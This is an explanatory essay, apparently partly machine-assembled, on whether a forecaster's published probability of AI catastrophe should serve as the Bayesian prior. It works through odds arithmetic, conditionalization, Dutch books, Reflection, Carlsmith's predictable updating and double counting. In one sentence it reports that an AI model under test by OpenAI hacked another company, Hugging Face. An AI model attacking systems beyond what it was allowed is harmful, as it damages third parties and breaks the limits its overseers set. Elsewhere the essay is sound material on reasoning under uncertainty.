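# Should a forecaster's stated position serve as the prior when weighing evidence on AI risk?

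## The question and the arithmetic behind it

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often publish a probability that the technology will end in disaster, or a year by which they expect machines to be able to do most human work. Bayes' rule is the textbook way to revise such a number when new evidence comes in, but it requires a starting probability, called the prior. A forecaster who has already published a probability can use it as the prior or set a new one before looking at the evidence. These choices can lead to very different conclusions.

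Suppose that in January 2025 an analyst published a 10% probability of AI catastrophe (an outcome such as human extinction or mass death caused by AI) by 2100. Late in 2026 she reviews what has happened since. She could start her calculation from 10%, or from a figure she reached some other way, such as 2% based on the historical record of other dangerous technologies.

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A forecaster's prior is her credence before she takes a specified body of evidence into account, and her posterior is her credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, connects the two. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

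The sum is easiest in odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it isn't. A probability of 10% is 10 against 90, or odds of 1 to 9. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a murder investigation as an example. A detective starts out thinking Miss Scarlet is twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer, so the odds of Plum to Scarlet are 1 to 2. The detective then learns that the weapon was a lead pipe. If Plum were the killer, he would use a pipe about 60% of the time; if Scarlet were, she would use one about 6% of the time. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 10 gives 10 to 2, so Plum is now five times as likely as Scarlet to be the killer. Likelihoods of 6% and 0.6% would have led to the same odds, because only the ratio between them matters.

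Now suppose the analyst judges that the incidents and test results of 2025 and 2026 were three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. From 10%, her odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3 in 12, or 25%. From 2%, they go from 1 to 49 to 3 to 49, which is 3 in 52, or about 5.8%. Other ratios work the same way:

| Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior | Posterior from a 2% prior |
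|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (evidence against catastrophe) | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 (evidence with no bearing) | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 53% | 17% |
| 100 | 92% | 67% |

Odds of 1 to 9 are about 5.4 times as high as odds of 1 to 49, and that factor stays the same in every row. Her choice of starting point therefore changes her answer more than the nearly two years of evidence does, because the evidence multiplies her odds by only 3. To get from 2% to 25%, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 16. The choice matters less when the evidence is very strong. At a ratio of 100, she would think catastrophe more likely than not from either starting point.

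*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates the probability that various AI systems are conscious, also reports posteriors that depend heavily on the prior, but the ranking of the systems was the same under every prior tested. People with very different priors can still agree on which way the evidence points and how strongly, even when they disagree on the final probability.

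### What a stated position looks like

A stated position is a probability or date that the analyst has already published, along with when she published it. If she starts the calculation from it, it becomes a stated-position prior.

To use the number, a reader has to know which event it refers to and what period it covers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, specified both in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). This is a lower bound, so it establishes only that the prior odds are higher than 1 to 9.

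Most statements are looser. The campaign group PauseAI collects them in its *List of p(doom) values*, where "p(doom)" is the usual shorthand for the probability of a very bad outcome from AI. PauseAI warns that contributors use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. Publication dates matter too. PauseAI notes an early figure of 10% for Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, and a later remark that a good outcome was "kinda 50-50", while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 10% to 20%. A calculation that takes "Hinton's view" as its prior could use any of these.

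A much fuller example is *My AI Opinions* (2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander set out his forecasts in one place after someone had misread them. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and lists arguments for earlier and later dates. His forecasts for what happens after AGI include how long it will take to reach the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than 3 years, 50% less than 10 and 75% less than 50. He acknowledges that this estimate is less solid than his AGI dates, calling it a "hand-wavey attempt" to multiply some of his other numbers. For the AGI dates, he can point to measured trends in the length of task that AI systems complete.

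### When the prior is a curve

Alexander's three AGI dates are points on a timeline forecast, which is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined capability. Using such a forecast as a prior means using the whole distribution. A single year can mislead, because the most likely year may be far from the median, the date with half the probability on either side. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes AGI forecasts on the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold that peaked around the end of 2027 but had their median in 2031, so either year was a fair summary of them.

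To apply Bayes' rule to a curve, the analyst multiplies the probability of each arrival year by how probable the evidence would be if AGI arrived in that year, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The simplest evidence is that AGI has not arrived yet. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI in Alexander's sense. The 25% he had placed on that year or earlier drops to zero, and the remaining 75% is scaled up to 100%. His chance of AGI by 2034 falls from 50% to 33% (25 out of 75), and his chance by 2045 falls from 75% to 67% (50 out of 75). If the probability is spread evenly between those two dates, his median moves from 2034 to about 2039 or 2040. It would move by more than five years without any change in his opinions about how AI works. This calculation requires the probabilities he gave for other dates as well as his 2034 median.

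Similarly, a bare probability like the analyst's 10% may not show how firmly she holds it. Suppose two people watch a coin that may be biased, and both give a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. The first has never seen the coin before and considers every degree of bias equally likely. The second started with the same view but has since watched 18 flips, nine of them heads. The next three flips are heads. The first person should now give an 80% chance of heads on the following flip, and the second only about 57%. Bayes' rule holds for both, but the three heads have a likelihood ratio of 4 for the first person and 1.3 for the second, who already knew a good deal about the coin.

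*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* used two priors, Uniform and Moderate, that both gave an average 50% chance that a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) is conscious. Moderate was the firmer of the two. The evidence raised the probability of consciousness under Uniform but lowered it under Moderate. So if one analyst publishes an estimate of 10% after years of study and another publishes the same estimate on a hunch, they have the same prior odds, but the same news might properly change their estimates by different amounts.

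### Whose judgement is in the number

A published credence may reflect other people's opinions as well as the forecaster's own reasoning. In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) distinguishes independent impressions from all-things-considered views. An independent impression is what a person would believe without deferring to others. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. Aird recommends that people keep track of both, act on their all-things-considered view, and say which one they are giving in a conversation. If everyone reports only all-things-considered views, a group can become falsely certain because each member's confidence depends on everyone else's.

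The line between an impression and a belief can blur. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Independent impression* traces the idea to blog discussions in 2008 and records an objection from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and another dimly remembers doing so long ago, it is unclear whether the second person's view is an impression or a belief. The same problem arises with AI, since most of what anyone knows about it came from somebody else at some point.

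Still, the gap can be large enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 essay, a forecaster multiplied probabilities along a chain of claims about AI and reached an "inside view" of 42.22%. He then gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, whose median was a 0.88% chance that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. This brought his estimate down to 17.42%. Multiplying the odds by the running example's ratio of 3 raises the 42.22% to 69% and the 17.42% to 39%. Most of the difference between his two estimates comes from the 60% weight, which he calls "largely arbitrary".

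Alexander's AGI dates are all-things-considered estimates. He says he mostly defers to the current timelines of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and leaves room for late dates partly because some smart people find them plausible. The running example leaves open whether the analyst's 10% was also an all-things-considered estimate. She would need to determine this, because if the 10% already reflects other experts' opinions, she can't count those opinions again as new evidence.

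### Independent priors and the evidence cut-off

The 2% in the example is an independent prior, meaning that the analyst sets it before the evidence review and without using her stated position. She can take it from base rates (how often comparable things have happened), a rule or an agreed convention. An independent prior has little to do with an independent impression, because it can rest entirely on other people's judgement, as it would if a group of researchers agreed to start from 2%.

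Either kind of prior needs an evidence cut-off, which separates evidence already included in the prior from evidence still to be counted. For the stated position, the natural cut-off is the publication date, January 2025. What the analyst knew by then could already have shaped her 10%, so only what she has learned since remains to be counted. The 2% may have a different cut-off. If it reflects only the history of other technologies, it includes no evidence specific to AI, and the ratio of 3, which covers only news since January 2025, leaves the earlier AI evidence uncounted.

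Using an expert's opinion as the starting point is a recognised method in risk analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Bayesian methods as a way to combine expert judgement, as the prior, with scarce data such as the results of a new model evaluation. It also warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile system failure, which makes the date of an estimate even more important. Hubinger spoke in September 2026, two months after an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anyone who uses his figure as a prior should assume that it already reflects the hack, possibly with more weight than the hack deserves.

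### Two meanings of anchoring

People sometimes talk of "anchoring" on a published forecast, but the word has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is a deliberate choice of starting point. An analyst can rationally begin at 10%, say so, apply the evidence at full strength, and arrive at 25%.

Psychologists use "anchoring" differently, to mean a bias in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they already have in mind, even when that number deserves no weight. The analyst would be showing this bias if she believed the evidence was worth a factor of 3 but settled on 13% because 25% felt too far from what she had published. Her revision would match a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Experiments on anchoring concern this bias, and they don't show that a published number is the wrong place to start.

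An independent prior doesn't remove the bias either. The analyst still remembers her 10% when she picks the 2% and when she decides whether to update on the evidence by a factor of 3 or 10. She may adjust either judgement to bring the result closer to the number her readers already associate with her.

### Four tests for a starting point

Bayes' rule gives a posterior for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, so the formula alone doesn't determine which of her two numbers the analyst should use. The choice depends partly on what she wants the analysis to do. If she wants to persuade, it matters whether a reader who never accepted her 10% has any reason to accept a conclusion built on it. If she wants the analysis to be reproducible, another researcher with the same evidence should be able to follow her steps and get the same answer, and a private judgement from January 2025 may be hard to reconstruct.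 Honest reporting matters too, because a reader who sees "5.8%" from someone who published 10% could think she had become less concerned, when the evidence she reviewed pointed towards more danger.

The last test is whether stated positions on AI, the analyst's own or other experts', are accurate enough to be worth starting from. Hinton, whose probability estimates are among the most widely quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios.

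## The argument that your current position is your prior

The case for starting from a published forecast comes from how Bayesian reasoning works over time:

1. A rational person revises her credences by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence.
2. So the posterior she reached yesterday is her prior for whatever she learns today.
3. If her stated position is sincere and current, it is that posterior.
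4. So her stated position is her prior.

If this argument is right, the analyst who published 10% must use 10% as her prior, because replacing it with 2% would discard whatever she had learned by January 2025. Philosophers still dispute conditionalization, but the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a published number is the forecaster's latest posterior.

### Conditionalization

When a person learns a piece of evidence and nothing else, her new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in the claim given that evidence. With A for the claim and E for the evidence:

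new credence in A = old credence in (A and E) ÷ old credence in E

The earlier revision of Alexander's AGI dates followed this rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the Principle of Conditionalization.

The analyst's 10% can be represented as 100 equally likely futures, ten of which end in catastrophe. If she thinks in January 2025 that a run of serious AI incidents by late 2026 has a 60% chance in the catastrophe futures and a 20% chance in the others, the incidents occur in 6 of the 10 and 18 of the 90. When they happen, she discards the 76 futures without them. Of the 24 that remain, 6 end in catastrophe, which is 25%. The odds formula gave the same answer with a likelihood ratio of 3.

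The 25% is now her starting point for 2027. If the next batch of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, she moves to 40%. She would also reach 40% by going back to 10% and multiplying her odds by 3 and then by 2. But if she went back to 10% and counted only the new evidence, she would leave out the incidents and end up at 18%.

Yesterday's posterior is a valid prior, but not the only one. She can start from an earlier credence equally well if she then updates on everything she has learned since. Some philosophers start from an "ur-prior", a credence set before any evidence. Even the 2% could be consistent with her 10%, if the AI evidence up to January 2025 multiplied the odds by about 5.4.

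### A bet she is sure to lose

David Lewis and Paul Teller defended conditionalization with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee her a loss. Their version is "diachronic", meaning she makes the bets at different times. William Talbott works through a small case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. He uses abstract propositions, but a bill in parliament makes his numbers easier to follow.

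A forecaster gives a 20% chance that a committee will approve a bill this month. She gives a 50% chance that the bill becomes law if the committee approves it. She also knows that if approval comes, she will get carried away and jump to 60%. A bookmaker who knows this makes two trades with her today:

- He sells her, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the committee approves the bill.
- He buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the bill becomes law. If the committee rejects the bill, they cancel this trade.

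Both prices are fair by her own credences. If the committee rejects the bill, she loses 2 cents. If it approves the bill, she gains 8 cents on the first ticket. The bookmaker then sells her a $1 ticket on the bill for 60 cents, her new fair price. Its payout cancels that of the $1 ticket she sold for 50 cents, whatever happens to the bill, so she loses 10 cents on the pair and 2 cents overall.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) gives the general formula for the sure loss. On a $1 ticket, it is the probability of the evidence times the gap between the credence the person will adopt and the one conditionalization requires. Here that is 20% of 10 cents, or 2 cents. If the forecaster planned to move only to 40%, the bookmaker could reverse the trades and make the same profit.

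She could refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on Dutch books raises this objection and adds that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would hand her a sure gain. The more serious problem is that she values the same ticket, in the same circumstances, at 50 cents when she plans and 60 cents when the time comes, though nothing she learns in between justifies the difference.

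The argument is also limited in a way that matters for published forecasts, because the bookmaker has to know in advance how the forecaster will react. He can exploit a faulty plan for responding to evidence, but not a change of mind that nobody foresaw.

Some philosophers reject the argument. David Christensen, whose view Briggs discusses, holds that a person's beliefs at different times need not agree any more than two people's beliefs do. If so, yesterday's posterior has no special authority over today's. Briggs replies that nobody could plan or draw inferences if her earlier and later selves were no more coherent with each other than strangers are. J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the diachronic Dutch book argument for conditionalization is invalid.

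### Today's credence is an average of tomorrow's

In January 2025 the analyst could already calculate what her estimate of catastrophe might be two years later. She gave a 24% chance to the incidents, which would raise her estimate to 25%, and a 76% chance to no such incidents, which would lower it to about 5.3% (4 catastrophe futures out of 76). The average of the two, weighted by probability, is 10%, the same as her estimate in January 2025.

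This always happens, because the ten catastrophe futures are split between the two branches and the average simply adds them up again. In general:

credence in A = (chance of E × credence in A given E) + (chance of not-E × credence in A given not-E)

If a forecaster conditionalizes, her credence after seeing a piece of evidence will equal her current credence conditional on that evidence. Her current credence therefore equals the probability-weighted average of her possible future credences, a result known as conservation of expected evidence.

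Suppose she says 10% but admits that she will probably be more worried next year, once she has seen the next generation of models. She gives a 70% chance of being at 20% by then and a 30% chance of still being at 10%. The average is 17%, so if she trusts how she will react, she should be at 17% today. Even if her credence fell to zero in the other 30% of cases, the average would still be 14%, so the chance of reassuring news can't justify staying at 10%.

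The same sum limits how likely a large rise can be. A person should never think her credence has more than a 1 in 2 chance of doubling, or more than a 1 in 10 chance of rising tenfold. When the analyst was at 10%, she could give herself at most a 40% chance of reaching 25%. She put that chance at 24%, so her later move didn't break any rule.

Another argument for this doesn't involve betting. According to *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013), a credence is irrational if some other number is closer to every credence the person might hold in future. By this standard, 10% would be irrational if the analyst expects to be between 20% and 40% next year, because 20% is closer to every number in that range.

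### Should she trust her future self?

Bas van Fraassen proposed a more general principle in 1984, which he called Reflection. It concerns what a person should believe if she finds out what she will believe later:

credence now in A, given that her later credence in A will be r = r

If the analyst learned only that she would be at 25% next year, she should move to 25% now, in effect treating her future self as an expert.

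A forecaster's future beliefs may not deserve her trust. Briggs describes a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it has no reason to believe now that she can fly. Forgetting can also make future beliefs a poor guide. A woman eating spaghetti tonight may know that she will later forget the meal and, remembering only how often she eats spaghetti, give a 10% chance to having eaten it tonight. That gives her no reason to doubt that she is eating it now. Many of the early objections resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens would make him lose his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) answered them with an argument that does not rely on Dutch books.

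Briggs's solution is that Reflection binds a person only if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Otherwise she should adjust her future credence by subtracting the amount by which she expects to overreact. In one example, a magician has a 90% chance of knowing how a coin landed and otherwise guesses, but he will completely convince his listener either way. If she learns now that she will later be certain of heads, she should become 95% confident of heads, because he is right 90% of the time through knowledge and another 5% by luck.

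A Dutch book argument similar to the one for conditionalization can be made for Reflection in its original form. If that argument is misleading, the one for conditionalization may be too. Briggs says that violating conditionalization is incoherent, while violating Reflection may show only that a person doubts her future judgement. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* disputes the test Briggs uses to separate the two cases, arguing that it is too strict a standard for coherence.

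The analyst can apply this correction by subtraction. If she expects a frightening demonstration to raise her estimate to 30%, but thinks ten of those percentage points would come from panic, then learning that she will end up at 30% should raise her estimate only to 20%.

### Carlsmith on worry that arrives late

In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to AI in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a better model came out. That makes sense if the progress surprised them, but people who already expected AI to improve quickly should have been worried beforehand.

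Carlsmith thinks part of the trouble is that gut feelings lag behind stated beliefs. He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to think the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but it still felt abstract. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre, how to imagine an AI killing everyone, the person said "whirling knives". For a time he took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong.

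He came to trust that signal less as he noticed his gut reactions to things he had already expected. In 2023, he read a paper in which researchers placed 25 AI agents in a world like that of the video game *The Sims*, and he felt more inclined to believe that humans live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see such an experiment, and his gut feeling hadn't reflected that expectation.

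His main example concerns GPT-6, which did not yet exist. A person gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". Asked about doom, by which Carlsmith means existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, the person answers calmly because GPT-6 is still far away. Faced with the real thing, the same person would be much more afraid:

| | Doom if GPT-6 is scary smart | Doom if it isn't | Overall |
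|---|---|---|---|
| Judged from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Using the reaction up close | 50% | 10% | 42% |

Someone who says 18% but will react as in the second row is open to a Dutch book. Suppose they agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so the price looks good. When GPT-6 arrives they value the ticket at $50, and they have to let it go for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

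Whether 42% is the better estimate depends on whether the later fear is reasonable. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a flying phobia who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate today. With AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. By the same reasoning, he thinks that if he sees advanced AI and feels reassured, he was probably too scared before.

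### From 5% to above 10%

Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used the term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The estimate came from multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

- 65% that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works
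- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 40% that systems which won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use
- 65% that some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage
- 40% that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power
- 95% that this outcome is an existential catastrophe

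In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith wrote that since he made the report public in April 2021 his estimate "has gone up, and is now at >10%", but he left the six original numbers unchanged.

In his later essay, Carlsmith explains what had gone wrong. An overall risk of 5%, with a 65% chance that the systems get built, implies a risk of about 8% if they are built. His estimate therefore implied that, faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that things would be all right. He realised fairly soon after publication that he would be much more frightened than that.

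By the rule about doubling, Carlsmith should have given less than a 50% chance in 2021 to a revision this large. He says new evidence may have justified some of it, but he is also willing to say that he was "just wrong". Anyone who uses his 5% as a prior repeats the error. If later evidence triples the odds, a prior of 5% rises to 14%, while a prior of 10% rises to 25%. Carlsmith could have found the problem in 2021, without new evidence, by comparing two of his own numbers.

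### When a predictable drift is rational

People can still reasonably predict which way their credences will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper expects to become more confident. The small chance of a very large fall balances the large chance of a small rise.

Hazards with a deadline work this way too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, one percentage point for each year. Her credence should fall to 9 in 99, or 9.1%, after one safe year and to 5 in 95, or 5.3%, after five. At the start, she was 99% sure that her credence would fall after a year, but she had no reason to lower it in advance, because in the remaining 1% of cases the catastrophe would happen.

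Worry can also rise predictably. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a passenger on a river boat. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. There is therefore an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise her estimate of the risk to 10%, even though she still expects to survive.

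A person might similarly think that advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably turn out fine. She should then become more worried as its arrival becomes more certain, but only modestly. Missing the sign raises the boat passenger's estimate from 8% to 10%, so it can't explain a rise to 50%. The example also assumes that the passenger can't hear how big the waterfall is until she reaches it. If AI gives earlier clues about whether it is dangerous, someone who expects a good outcome should at some point start to feel safer.

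A slow change in the world can produce a long run of revisions in one direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI progress has shifted to a faster pace. Each year's results have a two-thirds chance of looking fast if it has, and a one-third chance if it hasn't. Three fast-looking years in a row would take her from 20% to 33%, then 50%, then 67%. In hindsight she may seem to have updated too slowly. But at the start she had a 60% chance of seeing a slow-looking year and falling to 11%, so her expected credence after the first year was still 20%. One such run is therefore little evidence of a mistake, and a fair test of forecasters has to measure how far their beliefs move over many revisions.

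### Is the published number really her posterior?

By late 2026 the analyst has read nearly two years of news since she published her 10% forecast, and her private credence may already be 20%. If so, 20% is her current position and, under this argument, her prior for any later evidence. Even without any news, a forecast with a deadline can go out of date, as the ten-year hazard shows. A forecaster may also never have believed the number she published, perhaps because she wanted to sound moderate.

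A forecaster's sincere estimate can also be unstable. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith said that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. Conditionalization can't explain regular swings of that size. Someone whose estimate is 1% should think there is at most a 1 in 10 chance that it will ever reach 10%, and at most a 1 in 100 chance that it will reach 10%, fall back to 1%, and then reach 10% again. Carlsmith passes on Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once. If so, a published figure may depend on which part the forecaster was thinking about that day.

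Conditionalization also can't handle an entirely new idea, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities a person has already considered. Suppose that late in 2026, after the incidents have brought her credence in catastrophe to 25%, the analyst reads about a route to catastrophe she had missed. She decides that in January 2025 she would have given it 5%, taken from her credence in safe futures.

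She could add five points to her current credence and say 30%. But the incidents may also be evidence for the new route. If they were just as probable under it as under the dangers she already knew about, she should go back to January 2025 and start with 15 catastrophe futures and 85 safe ones. The incidents occur in 9 of the 15 and 17 of the 85, so her answer should be 9 in 26, or about 35%. Here, updating from the earlier starting point gives a better result than adding to her latest posterior, though she has to correct the prior she published from 10% to 15%.

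Finding a flaw in one's reasoning has a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines someone badgered into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say 1 in 10^50, then change it to 1 in 10^40. A perfect Bayesian who started at the first number would have given at most a one in ten billion chance of rising to the second, but this person hasn't seen any remarkable evidence. Their first number didn't come from a worked-out set of beliefs about potatoes.

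Carlsmith takes the same view of serious forecasts. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk of AI doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should give themselves less than a one in a million chance of ever finding 20% more reasonable. If that happens anyway, Carlsmith advises them to check whether they once knew something they have since forgotten, then say "oops" and move to whatever now seems right, rather than settle on something lower for consistency.

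## Counting the same evidence twice

So far the running example has left out how the analyst arrived at 10%. Suppose she started years ago at 2%, based on the record of other dangerous technologies, and that everything she learned about AI up to January 2025 multiplied her odds by 5.44, which took her to 10%. The evidence since then has a ratio of 3. In late 2026 she can combine these numbers in four ways:

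| Starting point | Evidence she counts | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Older and new | 16.3 | 25% |
| 10% | New only | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | Older and new | 16.3 | 64% |
| 2% | New only | 3 | 6% |

She gets the right answer, 25%, from either prior if she counts each piece of evidence once. If she starts from the stated 10%, which already reflects the older evidence, and then counts that evidence again, she gets 64%. Double counting is the main danger of using a stated position as the prior. The mistake is easy to make because a review of the evidence on AI risk naturally begins with the classic arguments, not with what has happened since the reviewer's last forecast. With an independent prior, the danger is that she leaves out the older evidence and gets 6%.

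Even a small overlap can change her estimate noticeably. If she counts the new evidence and also recounts one older study with a likelihood ratio of 2, she reaches 40%. If the older study was instead reassuring, with a ratio of 1/2, she ends up at 14%.

Much of the dispute over the two priors is therefore about which evidence to include in the prior and which to weigh afterwards. People who start from 2% and 10% may agree about AI and differ only in where they draw that line.

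But the agreement in the table depends on the figure of 5.44, which is her odds at 10% divided by her odds at 2%. If she gets the ratio that way, starting from 2% only repeats her earlier update and can't reveal a mistake in it. If she judges the older evidence afresh, she might give it a ratio of only 3, which would bring her to 16%, or a ratio of 10, which would bring her to 38%. Either result would mean she now thinks she misread the evidence before 2025. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that someone who has updated wrongly should adopt the credence she would have reached without the error. Conditionalization doesn't require that correction, and if she starts from 10% she keeps the error.

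### What the number rests on

To respect the cut-off, the analyst has to know what her 10% was based on, and few people keep a record of this. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, notes that people who give dates for advanced AI don't often say how they arrived at them. Carlsmith's 2021 report is unusual in giving an argument for each of its six probabilities.

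Outsiders can also get a well-documented position wrong. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responds to news articles that the group says made substantial errors about its forecasts. Anyone who took a prior from one of those articles might start from a forecast the group never made.

The publication date is only a rough guide to the cut-off, because what matters is when the information reached the analyst and whether her estimate changed as a result. A paper published in 2026 may describe an experiment she heard about at a conference in 2024, in which case her 10% may already include it. A 2023 paper that she first read last month is new to her, unless she had already learned its findings from someone else.

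Forgetting makes double counting harder to avoid. Meacham describes someone who learns that a coin landed heads and later forgets the result. Under conditionalization, she should stay certain of heads, because her earlier credence already reflects the forgotten evidence. An analyst's published estimate can also reflect evidence she has forgotten. She may have raised it in 2023 after hearing an argument in a lecture she no longer remembers. When she reads the same argument in a 2026 essay, it seems new and persuasive, and she raises her estimate again.

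### Two alarms from one test

Even when all the evidence falls after the cut-off, the analyst can count some of it twice if the items overlap. Suppose two evaluators test a new AI model for deception. Each has a 60% chance of getting an alarming result if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't, so either alarm alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. Both evaluators report an alarm. The analyst multiplies 3 by 3 to get 9, and raises her probability of catastrophe from 10% to 50%.

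She then learns that they used the same test questions, so their results usually match. Out of 100 worlds of each kind, the alarms occur like this:

| | Catastrophe worlds | Other worlds |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator reports an alarm | 60 | 20 |
| Both do, if the results are independent | 36 | 4 |
| Both do, with shared test questions | 54 | 15 |

With shared questions, the two alarms have a ratio of 54 to 15, or 3.6, which raises her estimate from 10% to only 29%. Once she knows about the first alarm, the second adds a factor of just 1.2. Sharing questions makes a double alarm more likely in both kinds of world, but the increase is proportionally much larger in the safe ones, from 4 to 15. She had treated a double false alarm as a rare coincidence, but a single flaw in the shared questions could cause both alarms.

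Multiplying is correct if the items are independent within each hypothesis. They don't have to be independent overall. Two good tests of the same thing tend to agree because both are right. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* explains this condition with medical tests. A sick patient who gets a false negative on a rapid COVID test is likely to get another from the same kind of test, so the doctor learns more from a different kind of test.

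It also gives an example from AI. Suppose a theory implied that training on human feedback wouldn't control a model like GPT-4 well. The training did work, which counts against the theory. Researchers then found that LoRA, a way to adjust a model that takes less compute, could also control such models. That shouldn't count much further against the theory, because almost anyone who had seen the first method succeed would expect the second to succeed too. The exception is a theory that specifically implied LoRA would fail even if training on human feedback worked.

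Most people never write these ratios down. They remember several times when the news seemed to point the same way, and may not notice that they were making "basically the same gut check repeatedly", as the essay puts it. If ten news stories each seem to deserve a ratio of 1.3, the combined ratio is almost 14, enough to take the analyst from 10% to about 60%. But if all ten describe the same incident, she should count little more than the incident itself. According to the essay, the numbers are probably wrong if the combined ratio is huge but nothing seemed surprising along the way.

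In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tried explicit Bayesian updating with a language model on 80 forecasting questions. The model searched the web, then rated how typical each batch of results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. Murphy converted the ratings into likelihood ratios and tested how much weight to give the sum of their logarithms. A weight of 1 applies the ratios in full, and a weight of 0 ignores them.

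The best weight was between 0 and 0.35, depending on what the model considered in its ratings. At 0.35, a combined ratio of 9 shrinks to about 2.2. Overlap between search results may explain only part of why the best weights were so low, because the model's ratings could have been poor anyway, and Murphy chose the weights using the same questions he scored them on. Even with the best weight, the explicit method was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability by judgement.

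### The problem of old evidence

Evidence the analyst already knows raises a more basic problem. In late 2026 she is certain that the recent incidents took place, so she could assign them a probability of 100% both in a world heading for catastrophe and in any other world. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the incidents wouldn't change her estimate.

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, made this an objection to the Bayesian account of science. Scientists often support a new theory with facts they have known for a long time. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained it, and other physicists found the argument very powerful. With T for Einstein's theory and E for the shift, Bayes' rule gives:

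credence in T given E = credence in T × credence in E given T ÷ credence in E

By 1915 physicists were sure of E, so the last two terms both equal 1 and the credence in T stays the same. If a little doubt about the measurements left a physicist 99% sure of the shift, and the theory implied it, a 10% credence in the theory would rise only to 10.1%.

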